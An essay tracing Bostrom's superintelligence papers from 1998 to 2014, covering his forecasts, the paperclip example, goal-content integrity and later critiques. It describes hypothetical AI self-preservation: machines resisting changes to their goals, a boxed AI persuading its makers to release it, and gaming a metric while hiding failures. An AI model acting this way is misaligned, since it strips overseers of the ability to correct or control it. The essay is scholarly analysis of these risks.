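# How Nick Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence reached academic print, 1998–2014

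## Bostrom, his arguments and the dispute over their origin

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who worked at Oxford University for about two decades. Between 1998 and 2014 he published a series of papers, and then a book, on what might follow if people built a machine far more intelligent than themselves. He argued that such a machine could have almost any goal, and that it might drive humanity to extinction while pursuing the wrong one. The book, *Superintelligence* (2014), became a best-seller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, as Raffi Khatchadourian (2015) reported in *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile of Bostrom in the New Yorker.

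The worry is easiest to see in an ordinary workplace. Suppose a company pays the manager of its call centre a bonus based only on reducing the average length of a call. A mediocre manager asks her staff to talk faster, but a more capable one realises that calls end soonest when staff hang up on anyone with a complicated problem, and that head office won't notice for months if she also stops logging complaints. The more capable she is, the more customers the company loses before anyone sees why. She also has a reason to resist any change to the target, because her bonus depends on it.

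The company can recover from the manager's conduct because an auditor will sooner or later look at the figures and the company will fire her. Her own scruples may also stop her before then. Bostrom asked what would happen with an agent that had no such scruples and was better than everyone around it at foreseeing and blocking attempts to stop it. An agent, in this literature, is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, whether a person or a machine. The argument does not depend on the machine hating anyone, just as the manager need not resent the callers she cuts off.

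### The basic terms

Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help achieve a final goal. For the manager, short calls are instrumental because they bring in the bonus. The bonus pays for things she wants, and those things ultimately serve something she wants for its own sake, such as her children's happiness. If the company pays her for something else next year, she will drop short calls without regret.

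A machine's designers might mistakenly make short calls its final goal rather than a means to satisfying customers. The machine might then understand that the company wanted satisfied customers and still have no reason to act on that. Bostrom (2003) discussed mistakes of this kind in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, using the terms "top goal" and "supergoal"; his later work uses "final goal".

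Bostrom defined a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His examples were social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. A program that excels only at chess therefore does not qualify.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, applied the term "existential risk" to threats that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become. A permanent worldwide tyranny could count, even if billions of people lived under it. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in *Calamity Theory*, calls the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high" because it excludes mass suffering on a planetary scale. The objection concerns which disasters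 deserve the most attention and does not affect the claim that a superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe.

Peer review is the assessment of a manuscript by independent experts before an editor or publisher accepts it. These experts are called referees, and a journal that uses them is a refereed journal. Referees can judge whether an argument is coherent and whether its author knows the relevant literature, but they cannot check a forecast, and much of what Bostrom wrote concerns machines that nobody had built. The strictness of review varies a good deal between journals, conference volumes and book publishers.

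### London, Yale and Oxford

Where Bostrom was at different times matters to the dispute over his ideas, but his website is a poor source for this. He took degrees at Gothenburg and Stockholm, then moved to London in 1996. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he then studied for a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics until 2000.

He wrote the 1998 paper during that doctorate. The version on his website now has "Oxford University" under his name, but he had no post at Oxford until years later. A saved copy of version 1.1, dated 10 December (Bostrom, 1997), gives his address at the time as the Department of Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method at the London School of Economics. He probably updated the heading while revising the online text, to which he added postscripts in 1998, 2000, 2005 and 2008. When the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* reprinted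 the paper in 2006, he was at Oxford and gave that address.

The London address is also rather weak evidence that Bostrom's department had any part in the paper, though it is good evidence of where he was. His dissertation was on a different subject, the use of probability theory to draw conclusions about how long human civilisation will last. By Khatchadourian's account, his advisers respected him but seldom agreed with him, and mostly left him alone.

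In 1996 Bostrom found an online discussion group for transhumanists and became an active member. Transhumanists hope to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans far beyond their present limits, and the group was run by the Extropy Institute, an organisation in California. Soon afterwards he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Khatchadourian's chronology dates this to 1997, but Edge's profile *Nick Bostrom* gives 1998, as does *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of the journalist Tom Ough's 2025 book on people who work to prevent catastrophes.

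Bostrom was a lecturer at Yale from 2000 to 2002, when he published the paper on existential risk. The website has the wrong address for this paper too. Bostrom's own copy gives Oxford, but the journal's version gives the Department of Philosophy at Yale, with a New Haven telephone number. Oxford's archivists confirm in a note to their record of the paper that he was at Yale when it appeared in March 2002.

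Sources differ slightly on when Bostrom moved to Oxford. In his CV he dates his first post there, a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship in the Faculty of Philosophy, from 2003 to 2005. A May 2023 copy of the Wikipedia article *Nick Bostrom* gives 2002 to 2005. Ough writes only that he had arrived by 2003. The CV is the better source, and the one-year difference does not change where he was when any of the main works appeared.

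The journal *Futures* printed *When Machines Outsmart Humans* in 2003, but Bostrom's copyright line is dated 2000, so he apparently wrote it before he came to Oxford, either as he finished in London or as he started at Yale. The other 2003 paper, on the ethics of advanced AI, gives the address of Oxford's Philosophy Faculty at 10 Merton Street.

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and he directed it until it closed. The money came from James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur who gave the university more than £70 million that year. According to Ough, only a small part of the gift went to Bostrom, enough for a few researchers for three years. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy but was not typical of a philosophy department. In a closing statement, its staff described an attempt to shield researchers from ordinary academic pressures.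 The researchers had no duty to teach and faced less and less pressure to publish in the traditional way.

The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Daily Nous reported in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* that the closure appeared to result from the faculty's decisions and that Bostrom would leave Oxford, where he had been a professor since 2008.

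### The main works

Bostrom named his two best-known claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would serve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The call-centre manager's resistance to a new target is a small example of this second thesis, since she would have the same reason to resist if her bonus depended on some other number.

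In his 2014 book, he combined these claims with the ideas of an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. The first is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each improvement helps produce the next. The second is a lead large enough to let one project or agent dominate the world.

| Year | Work | Where Bostrom was | Venue | Publisher | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
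| 1998 | *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | London School of Economics | *International Journal of Futures Studies*, vol. 2 | Not named in his CV or on his website | A definition of superintelligence and a case for expecting it by about 2033 |
| 2002 | *Existential Risks* | Yale | *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, vol. 9 | Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies | Existential risk as a category of its own |
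| 2003 | *When Machines Outsmart Humans* | Oxford when it appeared; London or Yale when he wrote it | *Futures*, vol. 35 | Elsevier | A case for taking seriously human-level machines within fifty years, and four consequences |
| 2003 | *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | Oxford | A conference volume on how people and AI systems make decisions, vol. 2 | International Institute for Advanced Studies in Systems Research and Cybernetics | A machine with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and a reason to keep it |
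| 2012 | *The Superintelligent Will* | Oxford | *Minds and Machines*, vol. 22 | Springer | The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Oxford | Book | Oxford University Press | A full argument from an intelligence explosion to catastrophe |

The publisher listed for 2002 comes from Oxford's archive, which received the paper in 2008, so it may be the journal's publisher in 2008 rather than in 2002. Bostrom co-founded the institute, according to Edge. The 2003 conference paper is hard to find in his CV because it is almost certainly the one he lists as "The Ethics of Superintelligent Machines". The more familiar title appears there under 2006, when the *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* printed the paper. Oxford University Press is a department of the university, so in 2014 Bostrom's employer and publisher were parts of one institution.

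Bostrom also did not invent everything in the last column. Khatchadourian thought that the book was not meant to be deeply original, and that its contribution was to apply analytic philosophy to ideas that had "emerged at the margins of academic thought". The dates show only that Bostrom published his definitions of superintelligence and existential risk before he held any post at Oxford, and that he published the paperclip example and the two named theses under an Oxford address.

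### The dispute

Some critics call these arguments an ideology of Silicon Valley. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres treat them as part of TESCREAL, their acronym for seven ideologies ranging from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Others answer that Bostrom worked at Oxford and published in refereed journals and with a university press. Both sides could be right on the facts and still disagree about what to call the arguments, because Bostrom's academic posts and the review of his manuscripts don't show where the ideas came from or whose interests they suit.

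## Superintelligence and its timing in the 1998 paper

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* is mostly about when superintelligence might arrive. Bostrom gave the possible danger only a few sentences, and the paper does not include his later arguments about goals. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He left open whether it would be conscious and what it would be made of, so a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue could all qualify.

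Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. Both can do things that no individual can, but in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Without this exclusion, asking when superintelligence will arrive would make little sense, because someone could answer that it arrived with the first large organisation. The version dated 10 December (Bostrom, 1997) lacks both the exclusion and the remark about consciousness, so he must have added them in revision. He never specified how much smarter "much smarter" is, or how many fields a machine could fail in and still qualify.

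Bostrom argued that computers would soon match the brain's processing power, and that researchers would learn enough about how the brain works to write software that learns the way the brain does. Machines at the human level would then help to build better machines, so superintelligence would follow soon afterwards. People would keep developing the technology because every improvement would bring profit or military advantage. Most of the paper is about the hardware and the software.

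### The hardware estimate

A human brain contains about 10¹¹ neurons. Each has about 5 × 10³ synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals to each other, and each synapse carries about 10² signals a second. Bostrom allowed 5 bits of information per signal. Multiplying these gives

10¹¹ × 5 × 10³ × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He considered this close to an upper limit, because large groups of neurons often fire together and so repeat the same information.

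Bostrom took his lower limit for the brain's computing power from the roboticist Hans Moravec. The retina picks out edges in an image, and engineers knew how much computing a robot needs to do the same. Moravec used this to estimate the computing power per neuron and multiplied it by the number of neurons in the brain, which gave 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 1,000 per neuron. Bostrom saw no reason to think the cortex, the brain's outer layer, used its neurons more efficiently than the retina. If anything, he expected it to be less efficient, since evolution has probably had more opportunity to optimise a simple task like finding edges.

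The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom projected forward using Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at fairly regular intervals, and tried intervals of 12 and 18 months. He printed the resulting dates without showing his calculations, so the calculation in this table is a reconstruction. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target speed to the starting speed.

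| Target (operations a second) | Doublings needed | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.06 | Early 2004 | Early 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ (rounded) | 16.02 | Late 2013 | Late 2021 | None |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (unrounded) | 17.35 | Spring 2015 | Around the end of 2023 | 2015 and 2024 |

Bostrom's dates of 2015 and 2024 fit the unrounded figure, so he presumably calculated them before rounding it. His date of 2008 is about a year later than the calculation gives.

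Bostrom pointed out that a tenfold increase in the upper brain estimate would delay the date by only three to five years. Even the thousandfold gap between Moravec's figure and 10¹⁷ amounts to ten doublings, or ten to fifteen years. The forecast depends far more on whether the doublings continue than on the accuracy of the brain estimate. Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or past 2012, and both of his upper dates fall after that. To support them, he could only list promising chip technologies and say that he knew of no direct reason for the trend to stop.

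The lower figure, 10¹⁴ operations a second, depends on programmers replacing groups of about 1,000 neurons with something simpler that behaves the same way. Bostrom conceded that they might not learn how to do this until they had already built a complete artificial brain, in which case the saving would come too late to help. He also expected AI researchers to get machines of a given speed up to ten years later than the owners of the best supercomputers.

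### Software, feedback and demand

Bostrom thought the software would come from studying the brain. He had little hope for projects like CYC, a database of facts and rules of thumb that people had spent more than a decade entering by hand. He preferred a machine with cameras and microphones that would learn as a child does, partly through contact with adults. Its designers would need to know roughly how a newborn's brain is wired and what learning rules the brain uses. He guessed there might be only two or three such rules.

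Bostrom was more worried about the brain's wiring, because if every mental ability depended on its own intricate inborn circuit, copying them all could be hopeless. But he cited evidence that the cortex is flexible. When researchers rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. He added that humans had outstripped other animals too recently for evolution to have built much specialised knowledge into the human cortex.

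Bostrom concluded from this that neuroscientists might know enough by about 2012, though he called the fifteen-year figure "a wild guess". The findings on ferrets and Braille readers are good evidence that a few general rules account for much of what the cortex does. But the date depends on how quickly someone would discover those rules, and the findings have no bearing on that.

Bostrom expected machines that reached the human level to help build their successors, an idea he modelled formally in the 2014 book. Even without such help, hardware twice as fast would let the same program think twice as fast, and a few more doublings would produce what he called weak superintelligence, a mind with roughly human abilities running at much greater speed. Machines could also copy skills directly from each other, whereas every new surgeon has to train from the beginning. But speed alone may not produce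 an intellect that meets his definition, since someone who cannot follow a proof in a day may not follow it in a hundred days either.

Bostrom thought money and military advantage would drive demand for AI at every stage of its development, with no natural place to stop. He allowed that machines at or above the human level might meet strong political opposition, because people might see superintelligence as a threat to the survival of the species. He called it contentious whether programmers could guarantee that a superintelligence would be obedient or at least harmless. He thought people would build one if they had that guarantee and would probably build one even without it, because some would not mind machines gradually displacing humans and others would want the profits too much to agree on a ban.

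### How the forecasts have done

Bostrom revisited his forecasts in the paper's postscripts. In August 2000 he thought hardware was running ahead of schedule, because IBM was working on Blue Gene, a supercomputer expected to exceed 10¹⁵ operations a second around 2005. In October 2005 the fastest machine in the world was Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10¹⁴. This was about a quarter of the speed he had reported in 2000, but it was well past Moravec's estimate, and the date fell within the range of 2004 to 2008. He also noted that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

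In March 2008 Bostrom explained that he had outlined "the case" for superhuman AI in the first third of the century without meaning to deny that there was a case against it. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. In the original abstract he had referred to the case for believing that "we will have" it by then, which readers could understandably take as a prediction.

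Supercomputers have passed Bostrom's upper hardware figure too. In June 2026 TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, put the Chinese machine LineShine first, at about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is 22 times Bostrom's rounded figure and about nine times the unrounded one. Its American predecessor, El Capitan, had led the ranking since November 2024 and is listed at 1.8 × 10¹⁸ in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), so the best machines had passed his upper figure by the end of his range. By the same kind of arithmetic as in the table, the record doubled about every 13 months from 1997 to 2005 and about every 19 months from then to June 2026. Growth continued beyond the fifteen years for which he trusted it, but slightly more slowly than either of the rates he assumed.

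Bostrom did not foresee that AI companies would overtake the supercomputing centres. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch measures this capacity in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. The two largest sites together had the equivalent of about 2.1 million H100s in November 2026, as ITPro reported in *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). On average, each could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, ten thousand times Bostrom's upper figure. Supercomputer rankings use more precise arithmetic, so comparing these figures directly overstates the lead over LineShine. A data centre may also divide its chips among many jobs, as Epoch AI noted in *Largest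 AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

His software forecast was less accurate. Neuroscientists had not worked out the brain's learning rules by 2012, and today's language models learn by backpropagation, which adjusts each connection in a network according to its contribution to the error. Bostrom had doubted that this method would work for large networks, because training times rose so steeply. Backpropagation also needs a correct answer for every training example, and he could not see where those would come from outside specialised tasks. Ordinary text supplies them, because a model's prediction of the next word can be checked against the word that actually follows. The design behind these models dates from 2017, three years after Bostrom's book, as Quillette (2024) pointed out. He was right that networks that learn would go further than databases filled by hand, but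 engineers trained them without waiting for neuroscience.

Many specialists used to think superintelligence was much further off. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed members of a leading association of AI researchers, and 92% placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon, including about a quarter who thought it would never happen (BioEdge, 2025). One respondent expected it to take centuries. Those answers predate large language models and are a poor guide to what the same people would say now. Bostrom has become more confident, though his date of 2033 has yet to arrive. "It's all happening now," he told the London Standard, in remarks that Futurism reported in *Philosopher's Groan*, and he described the world as on track towards machines as intelligent as humans. He has offered no comparable calculation for the software, so this remains one informed person's impression.

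### The exchange in Futures

*When Machines Outsmart Humans* appeared in the journal *Futures* in 2003, but Bostrom wrote it in 1999, according to *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, his reply to its critics. He would then have been in London, still working on his doctorate. In the article he argued that nobody had good grounds for dismissing the possibility of human-level machine intelligence within fifty years, a more modest claim than he had made in 1998.

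Bostrom kept the range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second but assumed a slower doubling time of two years, and he expected the best supercomputer to reach 10¹⁷ before 2019. That date relies on Blue Gene arriving as planned in 2005 with 10¹⁵ operations a second, since the remaining 6.6 doublings would then take until 2018. Starting from the best machine he listed as already running, at about 10¹³, gives a date of about 2026. He wrote that the exact numbers did not matter much, and for his purposes he was right, because both dates fall well before 2050.

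The article described a second way to get the software. Tiny machines might one day take apart a frozen brain and record the position of every neuron and synapse, providing the data for a simulation. Nobody would need to understand how the brain thinks to copy it. Bostrom acknowledged that this sounded like science fiction, and it depended on a technology that did not exist.

He then drew four consequences from human-level AI:

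- Anyone with the hardware could copy an artificial mind at almost no cost, so there could soon be a great many of them.
- Machines would soon surpass humans. At one doubling every two years, they would think more than a hundred times faster within fourteen years.
- Research in other fields would speed up, because machines would do it better than people.
- The machines would be capable of making their own plans, so it would be a mistake to think of them merely as tools.

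Bostrom was more careful about the second of these than he had been in 1998. He allowed that AI research might get harder once researchers had made the easy improvements, and saw no clear way to predict whether it would.

*Futures* published five commentaries with the article. In his reply, Bostrom restated his position, saying there was a "substantial probability" that machines would outsmart humans within fifty years. This was a stronger claim than the article's conclusion that nobody should dismiss the idea.

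Ellen Jenkins thought Bostrom had confused progress on AI's modest practical goals with progress towards its most ambitious ones. She was also astonished that he considered a machine's contact with the world a trivial problem, solvable with cameras and robot arms, when human experience includes culture and emotion. Bostrom answered that people with severe sensory or physical impairments can still develop normal minds, so a machine could also manage with limited input and output. This is a good answer about how much information a mind needs, but a weaker one about culture and emotion, because these people grow up among other humans and already have human feelings.

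Jerry Ravetz pointed to the faults in ordinary computer systems and argued that software becomes so unreliable as it grows that faster machines bring little benefit. Bostrom thought this applied mainly to programs built from explicit rules, which tend to fail completely when one part goes wrong. Brains work reliably even though individual neurons do not, and he expected software modelled on brains to tolerate errors in the same way.

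Steve Fuller accepted that such machines might come but doubted that they would matter much. He argued that history depends on knowledge that a critical mass of reasonably well-off people can use, and that Bostrom had given no reason to expect superhuman computers to reach ordinary middle-class people. Bostrom replied that copying would be cheap, and that even if only a few people had the machines at first, the machines' inventions could affect everyone.

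Rakesh Kapoor objected that AI has no moral values and asked whether it would do anything for the 1.2 billion people then living on less than a dollar a day. Bostrom agreed that such inequality was tragic but thought a technology could be worth having even if it didn't solve every major problem. He declined to estimate whether machine intelligence would raise or lower the total risk to humanity. Bostrom thought the fifth commentator, Graham Molitor, seemed to accept all his main claims.

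### From computing power to intelligence

Jenkins also complained that Bostrom treated processing speed as a measure of intelligence. Bostrom denied this. He wrote that the brain estimate concerned only the hardware needed to replicate human thinking, and that a machine's intelligence also depends on its software.

This is fair to the *Futures* article, but Bostrom had given hardware a larger role in the 1998 paper. He blamed AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s on computers that had about the processing power of an insect, and said they had achieved about the intelligence of one. He reasoned that much faster machines would soon remove this cause of failure. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second by 2005, but there was still no human-level AI a decade later, after the longest delay Bostrom had allowed for AI researchers to catch up. Either the brain needs more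 than Moravec's figure or software was a serious obstacle of its own.

Later work has not settled how much computing the brain does. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom cited a new estimate, based on the early stages of hearing, that matched the earlier figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates extrapolate from the first steps of perception, and reasoning or language might need far more computing per neuron.

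The Blue Brain project pointed to a much higher number. The Swiss university EPFL and IBM launched it in 2005 to simulate a column of 10,000 cortical neurons in fine biological detail, on a computer performing about 2.3 × 10¹³ operations a second. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which implies a brain of about 10¹⁰ neurons. With the 10¹¹ neurons of his original estimate, the same calculation gives about 2 × 10²⁰, two thousand times his upper limit of 10¹⁷.

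The estimates differ so widely because they assume different levels of detail, and nobody knew how much of a neuron's chemistry and electrical behaviour a machine must reproduce to think. Bostrom expected simple standard units to be enough. A single H100 is already about ten times as fast as necessary if Moravec was right, but even LineShine is nine to ninety times too slow if a machine must reproduce everything in the Blue Brain simulation.

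All these figures describe the speed needed to run a brain, not the total computation needed to educate one. A brain performing 10¹⁷ operations a second performs about 6 × 10²⁵ in its first twenty years. A data centre with a million H100s could match that total in under a day at peak speed, although real programs rarely reach the peak. By Bostrom's estimates, AI companies now have far more computing power than a human upbringing requires. Whether they can use it to build superintelligence by 2033 depends on the software, and Bostrom had no equivalent of Moore's law for predicting software progress.

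## Fixed goals and the paperclip example in the 2003 paper

In his 1998 writing on superintelligence, Bostrom focused on when it might arrive and said very little about its goals. He took up those goals in the 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which is about five pages long. He said he had room only for "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas", and he supported most of his claims with only a sentence or two. He argued more fully for one claim, that a machine would keep whatever top goal it started with.

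### How superintelligence differs from other inventions

Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be better than people at inventing, so it might be the last invention humans ever needed to make. Earlier inventions such as engines and telephones had extended what people could do, but people still did the inventing. He expected a superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people can already foresee, such as weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, treatments to end ageing and ways to revive people frozen after death. He linked these to molecular manufacturing, then only a proposal for building objects molecule by molecule.

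Bostrom also suggested that the last stage, from human-level AI to superintelligence, might take "days rather than years". He thought it would be much easier than getting from existing computers to human-level AI. He had no calculation to support this timing, and he had been more cautious about the pace in his *Futures* article.

His other warning was against assuming, in hope or in fear, that a machine would have human feelings. Humans are rarely willing slaves, but Bostrom thought a superintelligence could plausibly have serving humanity as its top goal and no wish to free itself. He thought a completely arbitrary goal was just as possible. He wrote that artificial minds "need not have humanlike motives", which is a claim about what could exist and doesn't indicate what engineers are likely to build. He offered no real argument for it until 2012, when he named it the orthogonality thesis.

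### Delegating moral questions

Bostrom reasoned that if ethics is partly a matter of thinking clearly and weighing evidence, a superintelligence would be better at it than people are. People could therefore leave many moral questions to the machine. They could ask it to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. They could also give it a loosely worded request, as when the owners of the call centre ask for happy customers without defining happiness, and let it work out what they meant.

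Delegation only works if the machine already cares about what people mean, and a machine that wanted short calls for their own sake would not. Bostrom accepted that delegation could spare the designers a lot of detail but they would still have to get the first goal right. He thought the first superintelligence might have no rival and be able to defeat any attempt to interfere with it. Even if its makers confined it to an isolated computer and communicated with it only by text, it might persuade them to let it out. He cited "preliminary experimental evidence" for this, from a web page by Eliezer Yudkowsky about role-playing games in which a person played the machine.

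Bostrom concluded that the top goal should be philanthropic, or "friendly", and left open exactly what that meant. He thought at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. The total might be so large that even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life, and then giving everybody something would matter more than making the shares equal. This argument is reasonable for wealth but less convincing for power, because people with tiny shares could live comfortably and still have no say in how the world was run. He did recognise the related danger that the builders might make the machine serve only themselves or whoever had paid for it.

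### The paperclips

The paperclip example takes up two sentences in different parts of the paper. In the first, Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that goal. He used it to show that a machine's motives could be quite unlike a person's. In the second, he imagined well-meaning programmers making a serious mistake in designing a goal system, which could lead to a machine that turned first the whole Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

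Bostrom's example has no factory owner who asks for paperclips and gets too many, a detail that popular versions often add. He also did not say what mistake could leave a machine with this goal, so the example does not help in judging how likely such a mistake is. It illustrates that a goal can be harmless in a weak machine and lethal in a very powerful one, and that the machine need not be stupid or hostile to do the damage. The example assumes that the machine has this power, since a paperclip machine that people could switch off would only be a nuisance.

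Bostrom also described a less obvious failure, in which a superintelligence creates a world that people now think they want but that permanently lacks something essential to human flourishing. This example is arguably more useful, because programmers would notice that they had asked for paperclips but might not notice what was missing from a description of a good life.

Bostrom had published the main idea behind this warning a year earlier, in *Existential Risks*. There he imagined people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating machine, killing the person who asked. He also explained the error more clearly than he did in the 2003 paper: the designers had mistakenly turned a subgoal into a top goal.

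It is less certain who first thought of the paperclip example, which some accounts credit to Yudkowsky. Bostrom gave no source for it, although he cited Yudkowsky on other points in the same paper, and the two men moved in the same online circles. Authors may not think to cite an example they picked up in conversation or on an email list, so the missing citation proves little either way. The 2003 paper shows that Bostrom had published the example by then, but not that he invented it.

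An obvious remedy is to ask for a fixed number of paperclips, which Bostrom considered in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, using a goal of 32. A machine that maximises the probability of success could make all 32 and still be slightly unsure that it had counted correctly or that every clip met the specification, so it could keep using resources to check. Each test would add less certainty than the one before, but the machine would go on as long as testing had no downside and it had nothing better to do. A small penalty for each test, or a goal of being 99% sure, would stop it. The footnote gives a good reason not to rely on the number alone, but it does not show that a limited goal is impossible to write.

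### Why a machine would keep its goal

The paperclip machine resists correction because of a more general argument, which Bostrom called "elementary". It has three steps:

1. An agent judges its options by how well they serve the goals it has now.
2. If it replaces its top goal with another, it will stop working towards the present one, which then becomes less likely to be achieved.
3. So it will generally not replace its top goal.

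Suppose a machine's top goal is to protect a forest, and its owner proposes to change the goal to producing timber. The machine may understand that it would be content after the change. But it judges the proposal by its current goal, so it has reason to refuse, because the forest would be cut down.

Bostrom used the argument to reassure his readers that a superintelligence that started out friendly would not deliberately stop being friendly, just as someone who really cares about you wants to go on caring about you. By the same reasoning, one that started out wanting paperclips would not deliberately stop wanting them, so the designers might get only one chance to get its goals right.

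Bostrom limited the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal. Humans have competing drives and ideals that vary with their mood and circumstances, and may not have a top goal at all. He therefore recommended building superintelligence with an explicit goal, so that its friendliness would last. This advice depends on the designers choosing a good goal, because their mistakes would last too. Today's language models are instead trained on examples and feedback, and no line of their code states a goal.

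In 2012 Bostrom made a more cautious claim under the name "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. A reason can be outweighed, and he listed four kinds of case in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

- **Signalling.** If others can inspect an agent's goals, it may gain by changing them. An agent that adopts keeping its promises as a final goal, and lets others verify this, can make deals that nobody would otherwise risk.
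- **Other people's preferences.** Others may care what the agent wants, and it may change its goals to please or frustrate them.
- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent might have the final goal of becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
- **Storage costs.** Part of an agent's goals may cover a situation so unlikely that remembering what to do about it costs more than it is worth.

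In all four cases the agent still decides by its present goals, which happen to favour the change. The cases are exceptions to the argument's conclusion but do not contradict its first step. A designer could not count on any of them to make a paperclip machine harmless, because the machine would change its goal only if it expected the change to further its existing one.

Bostrom also described a case involving agents that follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Such an agent might believe that similar agents exist elsewhere and that its choices are evidence of theirs. It could then adopt a final goal of helping them, because doing so would be evidence that they had decided to help it. He noted that the agent could get the same result without changing its goals if it always acted as though it had that goal.

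Bostrom recognised that the argument does not fit people well. Someone who does not particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. He suggested that such a person might already want to become someone who cares in this way, or might want the experience of being a parent and accept the change that comes with it.

### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality. They argue that abandoning a goal does not violate means-rationality, because the agent has not yet failed to take the required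 means while it has the goal, and it no longer has the goal by the time the goal goes unachieved.

One of their examples is Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. This goes against the goal she had on Monday, but she no longer has that goal.

Critics of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* answered that an agent makes a mistake when it decides not to preserve its goal. In a discussion of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, one of them gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. While she still wants the wall blue, she knows it never will be if she doesn't press the button. The critic concluded that she is irrational when she decides not to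 press it, because she has to keep the goal in order to paint the wall.

The paper has a reply to this, which it calls the delay objection. According to the paper, it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of means you will need later, except when the means is the goal itself, because someone who abandons a goal no longer has it to fail at. The critic responded that not taking the necessary means is irrational whether or not a failure follows. This seems right. If Marian threw away her paint on the first day, knowing that she would lose interest in the wall overnight, she would still be acting against what she wanted that day.

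Another commenter put the disagreement in mathematical form. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, and *V*ₜ the agent's values at that time. One kind of agent maximises the expected sum of *V*₀(*s*ₜ), judging the whole future by its present values, so it has a reason to keep them. A second kind maximises the expected sum of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ), judging each moment by the values it will have then, which gives it a reason to adopt goals that are very easy to satisfy. Southan denied that he was assuming the second kind. In his view, abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything, because it leaves nothing unsatisfied.

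Southan agreed that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He also found it plausible that people will build machines of the first kind, which would protect their values. But he objected that this prediction relies on an assumption about how people will build AI, while Bostrom's thesis was supposed to hold for almost any intelligent agent. This is a fair limit on the argument, because an agent can be good at planning without judging next year by the values it has today. The paperclip machine, however, is described as wanting as many paperclips as possible, including next year, so it is an agent of the first kind, and the timing problem would not make it any easier to correct.

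*Instrumental Divergence*, a decision theory paper by J. Dmitri Gallow, gives Bostrom some more general support. Gallow asked what instrumentally rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were picked at random, and found a bias towards preserving those desires, "in line with Bostrom's conjecture". A bias is weaker than a requirement to preserve them, but closer to what Bostrom claimed in 2012.

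### With great care, as soon as possible

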